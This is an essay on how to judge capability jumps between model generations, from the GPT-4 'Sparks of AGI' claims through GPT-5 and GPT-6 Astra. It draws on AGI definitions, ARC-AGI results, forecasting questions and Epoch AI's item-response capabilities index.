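# Would GPT-4's successor show more than sparks of general intelligence? Forecasting and judging capability jumps between model generations

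## The claim about GPT-4 and the question about its successor

The American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that produces text), on 14 March 2023. That same month, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, reported experiments with an early version of the model. All fourteen authors were researchers at Microsoft, which backs OpenAI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any mental work a human can, though people who use the term disagree about nearly every detail. The paper presented GPT-4 as a start towards AGI but not as AGI itself, which left open how far the next model would go. OpenAI released that model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025 and has since moved on to a GPT-6 series, so there is now a good deal of evidence about GPT-4's successors.

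### Language models and their training

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a paragraph, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, repeating this hundreds of times.

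Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the first and most general stage, developers feed the network huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. Developers don't write in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. The network learns any skill it has in them because that skill helps it predict the next token. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, and is a common measure of the scale of the project.

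Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces complete answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. OpenAI used this on GPT-4 partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Since 2024 developers have also used it to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps matter because the model writes one token at a time and takes what it has already written as input, so it can use earlier steps to work out later ones.

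GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer is the network design that the whole series shares. GPT-2 (2019) could write coherent text. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with over 100 times as many parameters, and a refined version, GPT-3.5, ran ChatGPT when OpenAI released the chatbot to the public in November 2022. GPT-4 came less than four months later. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, though the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training it cost more than $100 million. Until then, a new number had meant a bigger training effort, and people could talk about "generations" of models without defining the term.

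A new generation can mean a new version name, a large rise in training compute or a new training method, and after GPT-4 these no longer arrived together. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September, and later o3, a stronger reasoning model. It released GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on pretraining, in February 2025. GPT-5 is one generation after GPT-4 by name, but the new training method had arrived with o1-preview, eleven months before GPT-5.

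### What the Microsoft researchers tested

Bubeck's group had access to a text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it and had not yet tuned it to avoid offensive output. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994. It describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

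The group then set aside benchmarks, the usual fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score any model. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, explained why in a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. The existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4. Worse, nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, so the model might have already seen the questions. It had apparently seen some of BIG-bench, a large suite of tasks, because it could reproduce a code that Google had hidden there to detect this problem. The group instead used tasks that they thought nobody had ever put online.

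The best-known example is a unicorn. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to describe diagrams as code, and it wrote a program that drew a crude but recognisable animal with a horn and a tail. Bubeck reasoned that hardly anyone would draw a unicorn this way, so the model could not have copied it and must have assembled it from some notion of a unicorn's parts. According to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a May 2023 New York Times report reprinted in India's Deccan Herald, the researchers then deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again. It succeeded, which is more telling than the first drawing because, to do this, a model has to work out from a list of shapes and coordinates where the head is.

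In another test, GPT-4 had to find a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in three spaced rows and resting the laptop on them as a flat platform for the bottle and nail. In a third, it had to write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The result also impressed the group, but it is weaker evidence because the proof is in many textbooks and only the verse was new. GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned against concluding that GPT-4 could do the job, because interviews designed for people don't test for abilities that people have and GPT-4 lacked, such as remembering the previous day's work.

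Bubeck and colleagues concluded from this and much other evidence, in fields from medicine to law, that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". Elsewhere in the paper they went further and wrote of a "true paradigm shift". Schreiner highlighted that phrase in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article on the paper for a technology news site.

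The word "incomplete" covered several weaknesses. Bubeck's favourite illustration of poor planning was asking GPT-4 to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the total changed in a given way. A person tries a few digits and checks the results. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random, got it wrong, and then justified the wrong answer because it was now part of the text it was continuing. It also made mistakes in plain arithmetic, though less often when told to print every step. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. It also made up facts, such as the gate of a McDonald's at Seattle's airport. It kept no memory between sessions, and there was no good way to teach it anything lasting without retraining.

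The 1994 definition, which was the paper's chosen standard, includes planning and learning from experience. GPT-4 fell short on both, so the claim rests on the breadth of what it could do, as Bubeck said in the interview. On this view, "general" means being able to take up any topic, reason about it, use tools and deal with people. It does not mean coping with every possible environment, or doing so optimally, which humans cannot do either. Bubeck called this "lowercase" AGI, and would have used the capital letters for a GPT-4 that had memory and could learn.

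### The objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied within a day or so. His main complaint, in *The Sparks of AGI?*, was about secrecy. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a good answer came from reasoning or from something very similar in the training text. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had pointed out to Marcus that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to its training data, which would spoil even a new test once somebody had tried it.

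Bubeck and Marcus start from the same fact, that GPT-4's training data were unknown. Bubeck gave up on benchmarks for that reason, and Marcus thought it made the whole claim untestable. Inventing new tasks partly answers this objection, and asking GPT-4 to restore a unicorn's missing horn answers it better than asking for a drawing of a unicorn. But Bubeck was only "pretty sure" that there was no such drawing online, and even after his group ran further experiments to confirm it, outsiders had to take the matter largely on trust.

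Outside researchers also could not repeat the work, because the group had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so outside researchers can no longer run even the public version there.

The paper's authors also chose the tasks and judged the answers themselves. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the Times that companies were turning the research paper into a form of publicity, and noted that the authors describe their approach in the introduction as subjective and informal. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois said the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" but thought the claims "really over-the-top". Bubeck and a co-author, Peter Lee, said they had not known how to describe what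 they saw and had settled on "sparks" for the title to catch the imagination of other researchers, which lends some support to Sap's criticism.

Marcus also complained that the claim could mean anything, and asked whether a calculator or Siri would count as an early but incomplete AGI. The comparison is unfair because the claim was about breadth, and a calculator cannot write a proof in verse or advise on stacking eggs. Still, the paper never said how much breadth would have been too little, so no result could have counted against the claim. The problem goes well beyond one paper. *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024) observes that AI researchers dispute whether the term means anything coherent at all. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Ringer, 2025) argues that talk of AGI creates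 an illusion of consensus and encourages bad science.

On balance, the experiments are decent evidence that GPT-4 could do a much wider range of things than earlier programs, and critics mostly did not dispute that. But the experiments are close to useless as a baseline for judging GPT-5. A later model may draw a better unicorn, but nobody can say how much better, or how much improvement to expect after two and a half years.

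### What GPT-5 was

At the end of May 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it was training its next model, which it said would bring the "next level of capabilities" on the "path to AGI", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reported. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a system of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them for each request. The choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the need for tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models by hand. Smaller versions of both models took over once a user reached a usage limit, and paying customers could also get GPT-5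 Pro, which uses more computing power for each answer.

In the same document, OpenAI lists GPT-4o as the predecessor of the fast model and o3 as the predecessor of the reasoning model, but does not list GPT-4. The phrase "GPT-4's successor" is therefore imprecise, because in August 2025 ChatGPT users were moving to GPT-5 from models that were already well past the GPT-4 of the *Sparks* paper. OpenAI still promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025).

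In the 2023 interview, Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not produce new knowledge, and that proving a theorem that no human knew how to prove would leave no room for ambiguity. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) returned to this test in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which presented four new mathematical results that they had obtained with GPT-5 and checked themselves. They called these contributions modest in scope. Bubeck was working at OpenAI by November 2025, as were half of the paper's fourteen authors.

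A warm-up experiment in the same paper tested GPT-5 Pro on a result about gradient descent, the standard method of minimising a function by repeated steps downhill. A recent paper had proved that no step gains more than the one before it if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change. A revised version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the unrevised version and asked it to improve the result. After about 17 minutes, it returned a correct proof for 1.5/L that took a different approach from the human one. Bubeck estimated that most experts would have needed a few days to do this.

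Bubeck and colleagues also warned that GPT-5 makes confident mistakes and then defends them, as GPT-4 had done with its digits. They added that small changes in wording can alter the outcome, so others may struggle to reproduce it. Reproducibility matters less for a proof than it did for the unicorn drawing, because any competent mathematician can check the argument, regardless of what produced it or how many attempts it took.

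None of this settles whether GPT-5 showed more than sparks, because the question can mean two things. One is whether the successor is general. The answer depends on the standard, and people who apply different standards to much the same systems reach opposite verdicts. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarised a commentary in Nature in which four academics argued that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist. Marcus noted after the launch how many people had sincerely expected GPT-5 to be AGI, and he took their disappointment as confirmation of years of criticism.

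Or they may be asking whether the step to GPT-5 was larger than the trend would predict, which a definition of intelligence can't settle. Answering that takes a scale, a record of earlier models on that scale, and a choice of which ones to compare with GPT-5. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety wrote in its August 2025 newsletter that GPT-5 was not a step change over OpenAI's other recent models but did look like one compared with the GPT-4 of 2023. Both can be true because OpenAI released improvements throughout the intervening period. The question about the trend and the question about general intelligence can also have different answers. A series of ordinary steps could eventually produce a general system, while a model far ahead of the trend could still retain nothing from one day to the next.

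## Deciding what would count as more than sparks

Before anyone can check a forecast that the next model will show "more than sparks", someone must specify which tasks count, how well a model must do them and how to combine the results. Researchers and forecasters have made several attempts. They broadly agree that general intelligence means doing many different things well, but disagree about whether strength in one area can make up for failure in another and how much learning matters. Most verdicts on GPT-5 depend on those two questions.

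### Breadth and depth

*Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), distinguishes generality from performance, which talk of sparks conflates. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and performance is how high that standard is compared with what people can do. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everyone. Above "Emerging", systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English essays are judged against those of adults fluent in English.

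A system reaches a level of general intelligence when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on a few. The tasks include learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues regard as a key prerequisite for generality. In September 2023 they judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made the models of GPT-4's time "Emerging AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that such models were already AGI because they could discuss or attempt almost anything, a view close to Bubeck's "lowercase" AGI. Morris and colleagues replied that a model with this breadth still doesn't perform well enough if its code or mathematics isn't reliably correct.

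They did not supply a test, though, and left open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass. They guessed only that the share would be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Showing that a system doesn't qualify is easier, because it only takes some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that systems of about 2024 still rated no higher than Emerging. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, argues that existing tests don't cover the whole of human cognition or compare models properly with people.

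Any rating of GPT-5 on this scheme is therefore a judgment. It was well past the median skilled adult at some things, but a Competent rating requires reaching that median on most tasks. On the fullest published inventory of its abilities, GPT-5 scores little more than half of what a well-educated adult would, and zero for retaining what it learns. That suggests a rating at the top of Emerging, the same level as GPT-4, though GPT-5 is much more capable.

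### An inventory of ten abilities

The inventory is *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the critic of the *Sparks* paper. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Because it consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed dataset, anyone can test a model by hand, but two graders may reach somewhat different totals.

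| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Some culture and current affairs |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Long documents, proofreading, spelling |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Mostly geometry and calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Deduction, planning, other people's beliefs, some induction |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images, and links between images and other input |
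| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Recognising and generating images |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Transcribing speech, speaking |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Thirteen of the 30 extra points came from reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, for working out what somebody else knows, and for planning, where the sample task is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip. It got half marks for induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern. GPT-4 had scored zero on all of these, which looks harsh for a model that had worked out how to stack a laptop on nine eggs. The marking is coarse because the table uses whole points, and planning is worth only one.

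Another 12 points came from images and sound, and these are weaker evidence of a smarter model. The GPT-4 in the table could not process either, so it scored zero on both by default, and OpenAI had added both abilities by the time it released GPT-4o. Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 30-point gain covers 29 months of releases and doesn't show how much GPT-5 improved on o3.

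Long-term storage stayed at zero, even though it covers simple tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the ending of yesterday's draft. Retrieval stayed at 4 because both models produce ideas quickly but invent facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. Speed stayed at 3 because both models are fast with text but slow with, or unable to handle, everything else. GPT-5 also scored zero on the adaptation part of reasoning, which is the ability to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong" after each attempt.

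GPT-5 already has the maximum 10 points in mathematics. The standard is an educated adult, so a model that proves a new theorem gets the same 10 as one that can do the calculus questions. The best models of late 2026 can improve on GPT-5's total only where GPT-5 lost points, and 22 of its 43 missing points are in the three memory domains.

### Whether to take the average

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. A model's total is the share of the marks it earns in each of the ten domains, multiplied by that domain's weight of 0.1 and added up. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference. Leaving out vision and hearing gives 34% for GPT-4 and 59% for GPT-5, and counting memory storage double gives 25% and 52%. No set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain.

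A rule that every domain must pass, by contrast, shows no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both score zero for memory storage and so fail at any pass mark above zero. Counting the domains that each model passes shows some of the difference. With the pass mark at half, GPT-4 passes two domains and GPT-5 passes five. At 90%, GPT-4 passes none and GPT-5 passes three: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

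*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against averaging because a high mean can hide a catastrophic failure in something essential. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They liken a mind to an engine that is only as good as its worst parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. But a person with profound amnesia would fail the strict rule, and few people would say that such a person has no general intelligence. The rule is sensible for deciding whether a machine can do everything a person can, but it is a poor way to measure progress toward that point.

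The marks may also not mean the same thing for machines as for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) leaves open whether an adapted test item measures the same property in a model as in a person, and whether conditions such as prompting and access to tools are comparable. Validating the theory on humans can't settle either question. Morris and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2023.

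GPT-5 was not AGI by either rule. By the average, it had closed 41% of the gap that GPT-4 left, which is a large gain for one version number, even if it came over several releases.

### Learning as the measure

An inventory mostly records what a model can already do. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected in 2019 that this is the wrong thing to measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that benchmark scores show skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data even if the system can't reason in general. If one person learns French in six months and another takes ten years to reach the same level, they get the same mark on an exam. Chollet wanted to measure the difference in how efficiently they learned. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability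 to pick up any human skill as efficiently as a human would.

The first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few "before" and "after" pairs, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers are of little use. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the contest's private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, against a target of 85%. A harder set followed. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3, at a medium setting, scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones, where scores below 5% are mostly noise.

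That set remained difficult for less than two years. The winning contest entry scored 24% in 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the December 2026 results, with a top score of 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and was the first big change of format, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced. It puts the model into a simple turn-based game with no instructions. The model has to try things, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games and that frontier models scored under 1%. GPT-5, then seven months old, almost certainly did no better than the frontier models, so by Chollet's standard it was far from general, and GPT-4 was even further.

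Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize scored at 62.7% in its standard setup and 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%. That score also came from the adapted setup. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

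The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets long. This extra memory affected scores far more than reasoning effort did. At the "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% without it and 98% with it. It seems Astra could solve the games but was bad at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should manage in the standard setup, which also treats every developer's models alike. But human players remember their thoughts between moves, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

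ARC Prize also compared efficiency. Before the launch, it had tested about 500 members of the public and set a baseline for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after models could finish the games.

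This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something new as efficiently as a person, but this measure of efficiency counts only moves within a game. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the 99.9% run, whereas its human players cost about $13 per game, and it had planned only about 150 games in all. The measure also leaves out any practice the model had in training. ARC Prize keeps the scored games out of public view but has published others, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that over a million games have been played. A developer could train on the published games or imitations of them, and Chollet's original complaint about buying skill would then apply to this type of game, if not to the individual game.

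### A question that a stranger could settle

Forecasters have a more practical need. Their question has to come out yes or no, and people who disagree about intelligence have to be able to accept the result. The forecasting website Metaculus opened one in January 2020, before GPT-3, on when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the early wording, under which a single system must be able to:

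- pass a Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
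- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees in the game, so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't count. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is sufficient evidence. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on it.

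Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, went through the list in March 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd questions and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. That tally is generous, because the question requires a single model to meet all four conditions, and Mollick counted three different models. Still, three of the conditions were clearly no longer useful for telling models apart, and only the Atari condition, which is about learning, remained.

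In September 2025, just after GPT-5's release, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 16 April 2027. In the second half of 2026 the question was still open, and the median was 3 September 2027. The expected date had slipped by almost five months during a year of rapid progress. One possible reason is that the result now depends on somebody running an old video game under the stated conditions, which no developer has much reason to do. A precise criterion can become outdated in this way, and the fact that the question is still open is then weak evidence that no system could pass.

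Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 met the criteria. A separate Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, resolved as "no".

GPT-5 falls short of human-level general intelligence under all of these standards, despite the disagreements among their creators. If "more than sparks" means a clear and broad gain on GPT-4, the ten-domain inventory supports the claim that GPT-5 shows it, mostly because of gains in reasoning and mathematics. But the *Sparks* paper had already acknowledged that GPT-4 could not learn from experience, and GPT-5, like GPT-4, scored zero on that ability.

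### The argument over the best models of late 2026

The AGI label was disputed again after Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, applied it to GPT-6 Astra. Marcus (2026) challenged the description in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day the ARC results came out. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". In an October report, EconoTimes (2026) observed that Astra's two ARC scores do not establish whether it meets this definition, and that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work.

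Those who say that current models qualify can point to mathematics, since Bubeck's own test of whether a model can produce knowledge was whether it could prove new theorems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. In the forum thread *anaguma's Shortform* (begun in 2024), anaguma relays an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had spent a year on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI researchers told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved that solutions can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The account is second-hand, but the result it describes is far bigger than the modest ones that Bubeck and colleagues published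 with GPT-5.

They also argue that the standard for general intelligence was never so high. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. "Weak" no longer fits a model that beats the median player at unfamiliar games and contributes to research mathematics. The model is still "amnesiac", but poor memory doesn't rule out intelligence, just as a forgetful person who relies on a notebook is still intelligent.

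The sceptics' best evidence comes from testing whether models can learn from their own notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes an experiment using the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. This part takes a person two to four hours. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models the rulebook, the card list and a map, and let them play up to 30 times. It encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of the games would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement from first game to last, and completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20 out of 21. They did somewhat better than GPT-5 and other models from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

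The details suggest poor judgment as well as poor memory. The models could experiment freely in most of the games, but they kept choosing similar decks of cards, although the best deck may be worth twice as much as the worst. They chased objectives recklessly and took more than three times as much damage per round as the expert. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added 2 to 3.5 objectives, and Epoch later got a larger effect from a more explicit guide. The models could therefore use good notes better than they could write them. The two ARC setups showed much the same with GPT-6 Astra. The evidence on judgment more broadly is less bleak, as METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

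Epoch AI's result has limits. The human figure comes from one experienced player, and there is no data yet on how fast beginners improve. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch acknowledges that they might play better with a different setup.

Marcus accepts that Astra is a genuine advance, and sees its use of explicit symbolic descriptions of the games as vindication of an approach he has long championed. But he doubts how robust the ability is, and expects the best performance in domains where a computer can check the answer and plenty of trouble in open-ended tasks. The strongest evidence on the other side comes from checkable domains. A proof is right or wrong, and ARC Prize, which considers Astra a step change but not AGI, concedes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. But the models failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers even though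 it also has a clear score, so checkable answers can't be the whole explanation.

For now, the sceptics have the stronger case under most of the written definitions. DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain inventory, Chollet's definition and the Metaculus question all require some form of learning, and models have been shown to learn as a person does only within a single short game. Those who call the models AGI have a strong case if the term refers to what a system can do in a single session. Repeating Epoch's experiment with GPT-6.2 Astra would do more to settle the question than another theorem would.

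## Choosing a scale on which models can be compared

The ten-domain inventory covered only two models, and ARC Prize has produced three tests since 2019 whose scores are not comparable with one another. To measure the step from one generation to the next, researchers need a scale that covers many models released years apart and measures the gap between any two of them. Two scales come close. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

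### The trouble with percentages

A benchmark separates models only over a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of a test that is too hard to separate two models and one that is too easy. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions, even though o3 was the stronger model. WinoGrande was a fair test for GPT-3 in 2020 but nearly useless by the time of GPT-5, and GPT-3 would have scored close to zero on a benchmark hard enough for GPT-5. Most benchmarks saturate within years and some within months, so no single benchmark can compare models across several generations.

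The usable range of scores is also narrower than 0 to 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

Even between the extremes of the scale, a five-point gain means little unless the starting score is known. A model that goes from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 95% eliminates half. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise from 1 to about 1.2 in the first case and from 9 to 19 in the second.

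### Putting models and tests on one scale

Examiners have long had the same problem with students who sat different papers. Their solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Applied to AI, it takes the chance that model *i* solves item *j* to be

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

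Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty, in the same units. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half, so a model has an even chance of correctly answering an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The discrimination aⱼ sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. Statisticians can't observe these quantities directly, so they look for the values that best account for the results.

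Suppose, for example, that an older model scored 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a medium one, and that a newer model, tested by someone else, scored 73% on the medium benchmark and 5% on a hard one. If we treat each benchmark as a single item, with the average score as the chance of success, and set every discrimination to 1, then under the formula the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty.

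Only differences matter, so the easy benchmark can have a difficulty of 0. A score of 88% has log-odds of 2, which puts the older model's ability at 2. Its 27% on the medium benchmark has log-odds of −1, so that benchmark is one unit harder than the model is able, at 3. The newer model's 73% has log-odds of +1, which puts its ability at 4. Its 5% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of about −3, so the hard benchmark is at 7. These values also predict the two scores that nobody measured:

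| | Easy (difficulty 0) | Medium (difficulty 3) | Hard (difficulty 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (ability 2) | 88% | 27% | 0.7% (predicted) |
| Newer model (ability 4) | 98% (predicted) | 73% | 5% |

The newer model is two units more able, but this difference appears as 10 points on the easy benchmark, 46 on the medium one and 4 on the hard one. Someone who saw only the easy or the hard benchmark would think the two models were close. The comparison also depends entirely on the medium benchmark, the only one run on both models, because two models can't be put on the same scale without some overlap of this kind.

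### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho and colleagues did the same with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. With so many scores, no set of abilities and difficulties reproduces every one exactly, so a computer searches for the set that fits them best. They used each benchmark's average score because results on individual questions often aren't available. They acknowledge a drawback of this choice, which is that splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its influence on the index without changing any questions.

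Real benchmarks also differ in discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. A rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI is therefore the same improvement as a rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The fit doesn't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the discriminations. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the older model in the example were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer one GPT-5, each unit of ability would be worth 10 ECI points, and a third model with an ability of 5 would get 160.

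Differences between ECI scores are meaningful, but ratios are not, so GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C. Under the formula, a ten-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight and on WeirdML by a little over two, whatever its starting score. The current version of the index gives each model a 90% interval, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

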